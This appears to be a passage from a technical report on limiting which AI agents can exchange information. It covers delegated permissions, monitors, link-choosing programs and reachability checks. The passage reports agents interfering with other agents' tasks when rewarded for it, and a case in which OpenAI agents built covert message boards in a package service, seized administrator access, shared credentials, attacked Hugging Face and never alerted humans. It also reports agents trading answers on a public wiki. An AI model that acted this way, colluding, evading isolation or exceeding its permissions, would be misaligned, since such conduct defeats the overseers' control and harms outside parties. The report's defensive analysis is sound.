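| Confused deputy: an agent uses a legitimate permission for somebody else's purpose | A note in an invoice persuades Q1 to pay the wrong supplier |
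| Token theft: an attacker copies an access token and uses it elsewhere | A stranger uses Q1's token from another computer |
| Privilege escalation: planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task does not need | P3 reads a web page and then calls the payment tool |
| Compromised helper: an attacker controls a helper that holds more permissions than its task needs | H1 compares catalogues but can also place orders |

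In their default settings, the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats. They also met none of the eight requirements that Dantuluri and Sundi derive from those threats, such as narrowing permissions at each delegation and making access decisions outside the model. The MCP authorisation standard partly protected against token theft, because it ties each token to one server, but the standard has no rule for narrowing permissions when one agent delegates to another.

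Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Their results show which protections are missing, but not how often attacks succeed. The frameworks' makers do not claim to control authorisation and leave it to the developer, who may well have added it. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, but they cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults.

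A reviewer should therefore assume that a helper has all of its parent's access unless somebody can point to the control that reduces it.

Dantuluri and Sundi built such a control, a program that issues a narrower token at each delegation. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper with its parent's token could perform all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the narrowed token listed only the actions in the helper's task. More usefully, the helper's access no longer grows when the company adds tools. Narrow tokens do not remove every route, though. If H2 may only write to a folder and H1 may only read from it, the auditors can still reach the buyers, even though both tokens are very narrow.

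### Permissions that can only shrink

A stricter rule is that a helper may never hold a permission its parent lacks. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, implement it in a monitor that runs outside the model. Each grant names its holder and a purpose. It also has a set of labels L for the kinds of data the holder may carry, a set of operations O, a set of destinations S, and a number d that limits further delegation. The monitor allows a parent p to create a grant for a child c only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's and

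L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p, S_c ⊆ S_p and d_c < d_p.

An agent needs permission to write to shared memory, as it does for any other destination. If an operator withdraws a grant, the monitor also disables every grant derived from it, so a helper that resumes after the operator has cancelled the job can't act.

This rule suits an enforced graph because it prevents helpers from opening new routes between the original agents. Suppose that each helper can write only where its parent can write and read only where its parent can read. If H2 can leave a file that H1 reads, then R2 could already write there and P3 could already read there, so R2 could already reach P3. We can replace helpers with their parents in the same way at every step of a longer route, and repeat this for helpers of helpers. Any route through helpers therefore corresponds to one that the search would have found before they existed.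 In the example, the rule would refuse the shared directory because R2 and P3 had no access to it themselves.

The argument holds only if the rule covers reading as well as writing. DelegateGuard lists the destinations an agent may write to, but it restricts reading through data labels and has no list of places the agent may read from. An operator who wants the guarantee would have to add that list.

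The rule also makes the whole chain depend on its first grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks on simulated office workflows, and the monitor blocked all of them while allowing 45 harmless actions. They describe this as a check that the program follows its specification, since every attack asked for something outside the grant. When they added one external address to the first grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor was still working correctly. A reviewer who approves helpers for P3 should therefore recheck P3's own permissions, because every helper may receive them.

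Such a monitor also cannot control what travels over a permitted link. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if it ignores the content of messages, it cannot stop an agent from sending secrets to a permitted destination that outsiders can read. In a test with a small language model, leaks fell from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked workflows, and all nine went through public comments on code that the agents were allowed to post. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines shrinking permissions with labels that stay on data when agents pass it between parents, children and siblings. A helper then cannot remove a restriction by forwarding the data, as long as the data travels through the system's own channels.

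#### Why the simple bound fails in L3M

L3M has the same rule, and part of it has a computer-checked proof. When an agent asks to start a child, the system looks up the agent's current grant and refuses the request if the child would receive anything beyond it. This suggests that an auditor could read only the grant stored for the agent at the top of the tree and conclude that no descendant can have more.

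Eisenach and colleagues found that this conclusion is false after a single generation. L3M keeps its records in Git, a version control system, where every agent has its own branches. An agent's stored grant need not list these branches for the agent to use them. If its child also receives access to them, however, the child's grant does list them. Suppose P3's stored grant lists only the buyers' folder, but P3 also owns a set of private notes. H1's grant can then list both the folder and the notes, so it exceeds P3's stored grant even though H1 has gained no access that P3 lacked.

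The corrected theorem adds each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions to the grant at the top, so a helper three generations down may have access to material that belongs to its parent, its grandparent and the agent above them. An operator should add these implicit permissions to the graph before running the search, which may otherwise miss a place that several generations share.

The theorem has two further limits. L3M checks a later change to a grant against the permissions of whoever issues the change. That may be a grandparent, so a helper can end up with a permission its own parent lacks. A person can also widen a grant beyond the bound, as happens with exceptions.

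The shape of the tree matters too. By default, L3M lets an agent write to its descendants and to the inbox of each ancestor, but not to its siblings. If all twelve purchasing agents were children of one manager agent, they could still pass messages to each other through the manager, so all 156 sender-recipient pairs among the 13 agents would be connected. Giving each cell its own manager avoids this. Eisenach and colleagues also warn that grants alone do not prove two agents are separate, because the agents may still share files or signal through the timing of their messages.

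### Permissions wider than the assignment

Many business tools grant permissions by role. An ordering system may let every buyer cancel any buyer's order, although P3 is assigned only its own orders. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested how often agents step outside their assignment when the software allows it.

In the main experiment, two agents running on the same model each had to finish a software release before a deadline. Each agent's written instructions identified its own release, but both agents had permission to cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on doing better than the other agent, whether the prompt listed the action against the other's release, and whether it stated what that action would achieve. Each model had 52 runs in each condition. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent interfered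 with the other's release when the prompt listed the action.

| Reward depends on | Effect of the action stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Doing better than the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Doing better than the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the prompt did not list the action, no agent interfered in any condition, even though the tool for doing so remained available. This suggests that keeping other agents' items out of a tool's menus and search results would be an easy precaution.

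It would be unwise to rely only on hiding an action from the agent. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions with an unlisted action, so some of its zeros may reflect a failure to answer. In an earlier, smaller test with a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs with the action unlisted, although Kanchi writes that no model did. An agent that can write its own tools might also find the action. The search should count the link as open, because hiding an action leaves the permission in place.

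Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs between them, including 20 in which the prompt did not list the action. Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising the test, which makes its result harder to interpret. When the models explained a refusal, about 88% of the explanations mentioned harm or fairness and only about 28% mentioned the assignment. This is a reason for caution about forbidden pairs, because much forbidden communication would look helpful. If R2 wants to warn P3 about an unclear order, for example, an agent that objects only to harm has little reason to stop.

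Kanchi limits the findings to agents that need broad permissions on shared systems and excludes agents whose permissions are limited to what each task requires. The environments were simulated and had at most two agents, so the results do not show how a group of twelve would behave.

Kanchi argues that organisations cannot rewrite permissions for every task because assignments change hourly, while DelegateGuard and L3M issue a new grant with each delegation. This disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because one of the defences that Kanchi tests refuses any action on a resource assigned to the other agent, which amounts to a permission for each task. The defence depends on somebody keeping the record of assignments up to date. In a revised version of the incident queue, without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24, and the other agent missed its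 deadline in 15 and 14 runs respectively. With the defence in place and a correct record, both figures fell to zero for both models.

The defence left one route open. An agent could exaggerate the urgency of its own incident to take the other agent's place in the queue, because it was changing only its own incident. Kanchi treats this as a way to cause harm, but agents can also use it to communicate. If R2 and P3 share a queue for a slow reporting tool, R2 can raise and lower the priority of its own jobs, and P3 can read the pattern in the delays to its jobs. Checking who owns each job will not reveal this link, but asking the question about visible traces will. Giving the two cells separate queues would remove it.

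## Checking software that rewires the pipeline

In some multi-agent systems, a program chooses which agents may exchange messages for each task, or for each round of a conversation, to raise accuracy or to save tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's work). The program opens links without sending a request to a reviewer, so the operator has to build the policy into how the program selects links.

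### How three designs choose links

*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the graph in every round. A manager agent announces a goal. Each worker then writes a public message for the manager, a private message for other workers, a short description of what it needs and another of what it can offer. A small language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the program scores how well each need matches each offer. If the score exceeds a threshold, it opens a link from the agent with the offer to the agent with the need. Private messages travel along these links, and the recipients keep them in memory for later rounds.

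DyTopo was the most accurate method in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks in coding and maths. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 6.1 points and ranged from 0.9 to 17.1. The maths sets had only 70 problems each, so the smallest lead there is a single problem.

The matching rule excludes only links from an agent to itself, so an operator can't use it to forbid a link between two agents. Suppose P3 writes that it needs to know which invoices the auditors will check, and R2 offers the audit plan. The two descriptions match closely, so DyTopo would probably open the link from R2 to P3. Raising the threshold would not prevent this, because a higher threshold removes the weakest matches first, and forbidden information is often highly relevant.

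In the system that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, describe, each agent chooses one of six actions per round. It can work alone, broadcast to everyone, send to one agent, collect from everyone, pass its output to the next agent for checking, or exchange messages with one partner. A fixed rule turns the chosen actions into a graph. A neural network scores the actions for each agent, and training adjusts it to maximise the reward

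R = w_acc × accuracy − w_tok × min(tokens used / 10,000, 1).

With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the weights were 1.25 for accuracy and 0.10 for tokens. Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks, and the best alternative, AutoGen, averaged 68.6%. The alternatives included six other methods that adapt the graph. With a Gemini model, Agent Q-Mix's lead over the best alternative shrank to 2.0 points.

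None of the six actions accounts for a list of forbidden recipients. If R2 broadcasts, it opens 11 links, 8 of them forbidden. If P3 collects from everyone, it also opens 8 forbidden links. On the maths benchmarks, the trained agents mostly chose to broadcast. If all twelve purchasing agents did the same, they would open all 132 links.

*Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guided Topology Diffusion, which produces one graph per task before the task starts. The method refines random noise into a graph over 50 steps. At each step, it draws five candidate graphs, and a second network predicts the usefulness û and token cost ĉ of each. The candidate with the highest value of w_u·û − w_c·ĉ then steers the next step. The paper presents robustness as a further goal, but this score has no term for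 it. The researchers tested robustness afterwards by making one agent give wrong answers, which lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 0.3 points.

On six benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the method averaged 85.7% and the next best averaged 84.5%. When the researchers removed the steering, accuracy on the school maths problems fell from 94.1% to 88.4%, so the score strongly affects which graph the method produces. The score has no term for forbidden links either.

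### Deleting forbidden links before selection

An operator could subtract a penalty from the objective for every forbidden link, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If Agent Q-Mix subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a forbidden link, opening the link would still increase the expected reward whenever it raised expected accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. That could happen on a problem that an agent can solve only with the forbidden information. A larger penalty would make this rarer, but the network trains on only 15 problems per subject and may choose the wrong links in situations its training didn't cover. Deleting the forbidden links is safer because the network then can't open them, however much they would improve accuracy.

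In DyTopo, the operator can give every forbidden pair the lowest possible matching score before the program applies the threshold. In Agent Q-Mix, the graph exists only after all the agents have chosen their actions, so the operator has to delete forbidden links after that point and before the first message. An exchange between P1 and Q1 then becomes one-way, from P1 to Q1. Because the network learned the value of a two-way exchange, it would probably need retraining with the deletions in place.

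Guided Topology Diffusion needs the deletion twice, in every candidate before scoring and in the finished graph, because each step can draw new links at random. The predictor may also judge the pruned graphs less accurately. It picked the best of five candidates 78% of the time on graphs like those it had trained on, and 73% on graphs the method itself had generated.

The published gains come from systems that were free to choose any link, so they don't show how much accuracy would survive these deletions.

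Under the purchasing company's original policy, deleting the 48 forbidden links leaves 84 for the program to choose from. Each of these stays within a cell or runs forwards, so no sequence of them leads back to an earlier cell. The operator can confirm this with one search over all 84 links together, which finds 84 reachable pairs, none of them forbidden. The program can choose among these links in about 2 × 10^25 ways, but the search covers every choice, in any order, because a relay can only use links included in the search. The operator needs to repeat the search only when the policy or the list of agents changes.

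The search must also include the parts of the selection program that carry information. DyTopo's manager reads every public message and sends the next goal to every worker. R1's public message in the first round can therefore influence the goal P1 reads in the second, so all 132 pairs are reachable no matter which links the operator deletes. Giving each cell its own manager, as in L3M, would fix this, provided the buyers' manager reads only the buyers' messages and the payers' manager reads nothing from the auditors. The managers should also decide separately when to stop, because if one manager ends the job for everybody once the auditors are satisfied, the buyers learn something about the audit.

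Agent Q-Mix has a less obvious route of this kind, because its network combines observations from linked agents, including their communication history, before scoring an agent's actions. If observations also pass in the forbidden direction, R1's activity could change which action Q1 chooses.

### How permitted links form a relay

Deleting the forbidden direct links is not enough if the remaining links can be chained to connect a forbidden pair. Suppose the operators approve the link from R2 to P3 so that R2 can ask about unclear orders, but they keep the other 47 backward pairs forbidden. After they delete those 47 direct links, the program can choose from the remaining 85. To keep the example short, suppose it chooses one link per round.

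| Round | Link chosen | Forbidden pairs that information can now have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 to R2 | None |
| 2 | R2 to P3 | R1 to P3 |
| 3 | P3 to P1 | R1 to P1 and R2 to P1 |

The policy permits each of the three links. Searching each round's graph separately would miss the relay, as it would with links that open on different days, because the agents in both DyTopo and Agent Q-Mix remember earlier rounds. On one of the maths sets, DyTopo did best with nine rounds, which is enough for long relays. Guided Topology Diffusion keeps its graph fixed during a task, but the same relay could form over successive tasks if the agents keep their memories.

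A checkpoint can fail in the same way. If order details may reach the auditors only through Q1, the operator might delete the 16 direct links from buyers to auditors. The program could still choose the link from P2 to Q3 in one round and the link from Q3 to R4 in the next, bypassing Q1.

To catch such relays, the operator can keep a record for each agent, listing the agents whose information it may hold. At first, each record lists only the agent itself. When a link from x to y carries a message, the check adds everything in x's record to y's. Before opening a link from x to y, the check looks up every agent in x's record and refuses the link if the policy forbids any of them from reaching y. In the example, it refuses the link from R2 to P3 in round 2, because R2 may already hold R1's information. If R2 had written to P3 before hearing from R1, the check would have allowed it.

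The check has to follow the order in which messages travel. DyTopo holds back all private messages until the round's graph is complete, so a message crosses at most one link per round and the check can run during the pause. In Agent Q-Mix, the agents run one after another and can pass on what they have just received, so a message can cross several links in one round. The check then has to update the records after each agent runs.

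### The cost of checking every round

The computation is small. With twelve agents, a round has at most 132 links, and each link copies a record of at most 12 entries, which makes 1,584 small steps. With 1,000 agents and every link open, there are about a billion steps, and most chosen graphs have far fewer links. An ordinary computer should manage a billion steps in seconds, though this is an estimate from the step count, not a measured time. DyTopo already scores every need against every offer in each round, and Lu and colleagues report that this takes very little time compared with the seconds a language model needs to write its reply.

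The check's bigger drawback is the work it blocks. Once P3 has read R2's question, P3's record contains R2. Because R2 isn't allowed to reach any other buyer or any payer, P3 can then write only to auditors, so its orders stop. Gregory and colleagues simulated the same problem with agents that stay restricted after touching sensitive data. One remedy is to have a fresh copy of P3 answer the question, and then to delete the copy and its memory, so that the original P3 never receives R2's message.

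Alternatively, the operator can approve a fixed set of graphs in advance and let the program choose only among them. If the agents keep their memories when the program switches graphs, the operator has to search the links of all the graphs together. Clearing the memories at each switch lets the operator judge each graph separately, but the agents lose the context of their work.

*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes close to this. A language model first proposes a set of groups, for example 16, each with its own roles and a fixed pattern of internal links. A trained generator then adds groups one at a time and decides which earlier groups send information to each new one. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.8% on six benchmarks with about 17% fewer tokens, so fixed patterns inside groups don't have to prevent good results.

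The purchasing company could use its three cells as the groups and always add them in the order buyers, payers, auditors. Since links run only from earlier groups to later ones, only three links between cells are possible, which gives eight possible graphs. None of them connects a forbidden pair, even if all three links are used at different times. This works only if the operator fixes both the groups and their order, which GoAgent leaves to the language model and the generator.

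### When agents revise their own workflow

Other programs rewrite the whole workflow, including which steps exist and how their outputs are combined. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects safety. The study used AFlow, which searches for better workflows by running them and keeping what works. AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer, then revised the workflow over 20 iterations to improve its score on ordinary coding problems. The researchers then gave the first and final workflows a set of requests for harmful code.

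| Measure | First workflow | Final workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The final workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at each problem and then used a further step to choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

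Repeated attempts may also have lowered the refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would end in refusal 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. But the attempts were probably not independent, because the experiment used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little. Telling the choosing step to consider safety raised refusals only to 13.1%, and 77.5% of attacks still succeeded.

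The result comes from one optimiser and one model, Qwen2.5-72B, which already complied with more than half of the requests before any revision. The experiment compared only the first and last workflows, so it doesn't show at which iteration the refusals disappeared. It also measured harmful code, not which agents can reach each other. Neither this experiment nor the tests of the link-choosing systems measured how often a path opens between a forbidden pair of agents, so they don't show how fast automatic revision erodes a graph's prohibitions. A direct test would give the optimiser a list of forbidden pairs and count how many have a path between them after each revision.

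The experiment does show that an optimiser can remove a protection that its objective omits, and that the resulting workflow can pass a casual inspection. In the purchasing company, a similar revision might add a step that reads drafts from all three cells and returns the best one to everybody. The step would raise no alarm because it would look like a way to improve quality, but it would make all 132 pairs reachable.

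A revised workflow therefore needs the same reachability check as any other rule change before it goes live. AFlow writes its workflows as code, so the check first has to extract the links from that code, counting a link whenever one agent's output enters another's prompt. As before, the optimiser must not have permission to edit the check.

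## Watching shared services: the OpenAI agents' message boards of 2026

A search for reachable pairs covers only the places somebody has listed. In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a service it had provided for installing software. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a dated table of events, so readers can follow the case as a history of links.

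### One repository and one credential

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and tools. The permitted graph had no links between agents working on separate tasks. Many agents had to install software, and OpenAI didn't want them to download it directly from public sites, so it gave them an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository that fetches software and stores it for reuse. Many sandboxes used the same credential to log in to it.

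Even ordinary use of this service connected the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, before any agents tried to communicate, they could see which packages others had installed. The shared credential also let agents write files. If we draw a link from every writer to every reader, each agent that used the service could reach all the others. For the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board in July, that makes about 1.44 million forbidden ordered pairs (1,200 × 1,199).

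According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to make the service fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this, and over time they added their own requests and replies. The credentials OpenAI had given them were enough to do this without exploiting a software flaw.

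### How the links opened, closed and reopened

The table follows both graphs through the main events. In the last column, a link between agents appears from its first use.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Enforced graph | Effective graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the service | Agents may use the service but have no direct links to each other | No exchange between agents on record |
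| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note for others, and other agents find such notes | No change | The first links between isolated agents come into use |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around this time an internal team sees board activity | No change in the settings, though a flaw lets requests through | Outside websites join the graph |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service | Agents can now add accounts and permissions | Agents start to share credentials and commands over the board |
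| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the evaluation run on | No change | All links stay open |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under load, and OpenAI takes it offline | OpenAI closes the agents' links to the service | The board on this service closes |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt service | Access returns without the shared credential and with some paths blocked | The old messages are gone, but a route for new ones is open and idle |
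| 8 July | Agents start new boards | No change | Links between agents, and from agents to the internet, come back into use |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Agents regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 13 July | Hugging Face's servers and several outside accounts join the graph |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects the activity and stops the evaluation | OpenAI blocks access to the service and later removes it | The board closes |

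The agents had been using the service to reach each other. On 26 May, they also began exploiting a flaw in it to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

After the agents gained administrator access on 26 June, they could change some of the operator's settings, so nobody could predict the enforced graph from those settings alone. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also recognised that the agents were using the package service as a message board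 and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, so the forbidden links stayed open with the knowledge of some OpenAI staff.

Heavy use by the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and, over the next two days, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. All these changes dealt with the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why the communication mattered.

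The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were writing to each other again. They had previously left notes in files, but now they put messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues point out that the permissions needed to install packages were enough for this. Some of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. Starting with an empty service removed the old messages, but it could not remove anything the model had learned from that period.

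The two reports give different times for the new board. OpenAI records the first message at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00. The two times may refer to different boards, since Wijk and colleagues also describe an earlier, less popular board in another part of the same service.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Agents read files from Hugging Face's servers the next morning and ran their own commands there that afternoon. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored and exchanged files in outside accounts, so those accounts became shared services too.

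Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, OpenAI received its own alert, about unusual use of accounts. It connected the two incidents the next day. Neither the messages on the board nor the attack on Hugging Face had alerted OpenAI's responders.

Also on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Information had therefore passed between agents in separate evaluation runs, and those agents may never have been active at the same time. A reachability search that included only agents active on the same day could have missed this link. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

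### What METR and Redwood counted

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of files. They also studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. They sorted the board's entries by text patterns and used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and classify the transcripts.

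Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. It grew quickly at first:

| Time after the first message | Agents that had posted | Messages, not counting files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. Hundreds of agents joined within hours, although the method of ranking routes by how many agents must cooperate assumes that larger groups are harder to recruit. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, but they also had similar tasks and were looking for similar information, so it is unclear from this case which of these made them so easy to recruit.

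One agent did much of the organising before the attack. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board and a much larger remaining budget, and it received that agent's notes about ten hours after the board began. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

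Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received an assignment that led back to this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. The figure counts all agents that ever received such an assignment, whether or not they carried it out.

Assignments seem to explain only part of the attack, and this coordinator was not one of its main leaders. The investigators' analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason each one gave. Of these, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 97 wanted information about the program that scored their work, or access to it. Stopping the coordinator on 11 July might therefore have made little difference.

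Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Activity then fell, but so many ordinary agents had also stopped that the drop does not show how much the remaining agents had depended on the coordinators.

The investigators describe several limits on their findings:

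- **Period and scope.** OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The boards of May and June, OpenAI's response and the later attack on its own systems were outside the investigation.
- **Missing material.** Agents also communicated in other parts of the package service and on outside sites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the service. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity.
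- **Reliance on a model.** The investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves. Their analysis agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Those agents also ran on one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.
- **OpenAI's role.** The company supplied the data and could redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

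These limits affect the figure of 700 attackers and the coordinator's 10% share more than the agent and message counts, because those two figures depend much more on the model's judgement. A simple text search of the transcripts found 1,196 agents that had interacted with the board, and the message counts come from the stored entries. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and found the likely sender of 99.

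### Why the agents turned to the board

Most agents that looked for help had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A task listed as "never solved" may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues report that the evaluation's developers estimate about 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method. Either that estimate is too high or models solved some of those tasks in unintended ways. The May incidents fit the same explanation, since the agents that wrote the first files and notes also lacked something their tasks required.

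Working longer made agents more likely to find the board. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, and agents with larger budgets took part in the board more often. An agent that has tried every intended method but still has budget left can keep testing the services around it. The agent that started the main board discovered that it could create folders, then worked for another seven hours before using one to ask for help.

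Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an approved collaboration tool. When it later reviewed its training records, it found that agents occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. Some left notes for themselves in shared systems, and other agents found the notes and inferred that others were present. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing unintended data to other agents, rose sharply.

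OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with the approved tool, where cooperation earned rewards. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from records of models that had received this training. Comparing them with a model trained without the tool would be a stronger test.

OpenAI still sees no problem with agents communicating, only with their using improvised channels between independent tasks. A communication graph is hard to maintain because a model trained to work in teams may look for other agents to work with wherever it runs. Switching off the approved tool removes one link, but the agent may still try to cooperate through any other service it can write to.

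OpenAI also could not count on the agents to report the open link. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the cheating or hacking, and none followed through. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a person. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their assignment.

### Erosion or a link open from the start

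The first boards illustrate the hard case in defining erosion, in which a forbidden link is open from the first day but unused. The agents already had every permission they needed, so an operator who compared the April and mid-May settings would have had no reason to expect a board. On this view, the link was a mistake in the original design rather than a weakening of the controls.

But the agents' use of the service did change, and nobody had reviewed it as a change to the graph. If we treat the idle link as a defect in the starting state and date erosion from the link's first use, that date could be 20 April, when an agent wrote the first file, 12 May, when another left the first note, or 13 May, by which time other agents were finding notes. The last date best fits the effective graph, because information reaches another agent only when that agent reads it. The 20 April file had already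 shown, though, that agents could write to a service meant for installing packages.

Some of the later events were break-ins. From 26 May, agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, and in June they used another flaw to become administrators. Those routes needed patches, but patching the flaws could not close the message board, which did not depend on them.

OpenAI's rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents were using it as a message board less than three days later. New workloads no longer had the shared credential, but agents could still write where other agents could read. The responders on 27 June had already seen agents use the service this way, so the open link was a known defect.

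A reachability search before the first run would have found the problem if the reviewer had listed every agent as both a reader and a writer of the package service. A reviewer who thought of the service as a place to download software might have listed the agents only as readers, and the search would then have found no routes between them. The July board shows that permission to name a folder has to count as permission to write.

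### A second case on a public wiki

The website collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts that AI agents wrote on public wikis, mostly on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet without writing to it. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to exchange answers, pool results and share methods for getting around their restrictions.

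An agent typically received five questions in a row, with plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a page of answers could save them the search. The agents began posting links on 24 May. From 16 June, they coordinated on a large scale and made around 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

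The attribution to OpenAI depends on several pieces of evidence, and each could have another explanation.

| Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anybody can choose such a name |
| Of about 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses | Many other companies rent computers from Azure |
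| Addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-fetching tool usually read the same pages within minutes | An outside customer's agents could use the same tool |
| Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI viewed the pages from 21 June, and the posting stopped a day later | OpenAI's staff could have been investigating a customer |

collusion.wiki argues that an outside customer is unlikely. The agents used more than 3,700 different names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for anybody outside an AI company. They also attempted attacks that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked. Taken together, the evidence makes OpenAI the most likely source.

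This attribution is still collusion.wiki's inference, made without access to the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's records. The reports that OpenAI and METR published in August do not explicitly mention the wiki, so they neither confirm nor rule out the attribution. OpenAI does describe agents in training that traded answers to test questions on a shared page. The behaviour is similar, although OpenAI's example is hypothetical and uses an OpenAI web address rather than the wiki's. collusion.wiki believes that the agents on the wiki were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

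The wiki agents, whoever ran them, communicated through a service that would not have appeared on any list of company systems. If P3 and R2 in the purchasing company can both browse the web, any site where one can leave text for the other is a shared service. An operator can't list all such sites, so it is safer to treat the web as a place that every agent with general web access can read and write, unless a control outside the agents reliably prevents them from posting.

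### Checks on shared services

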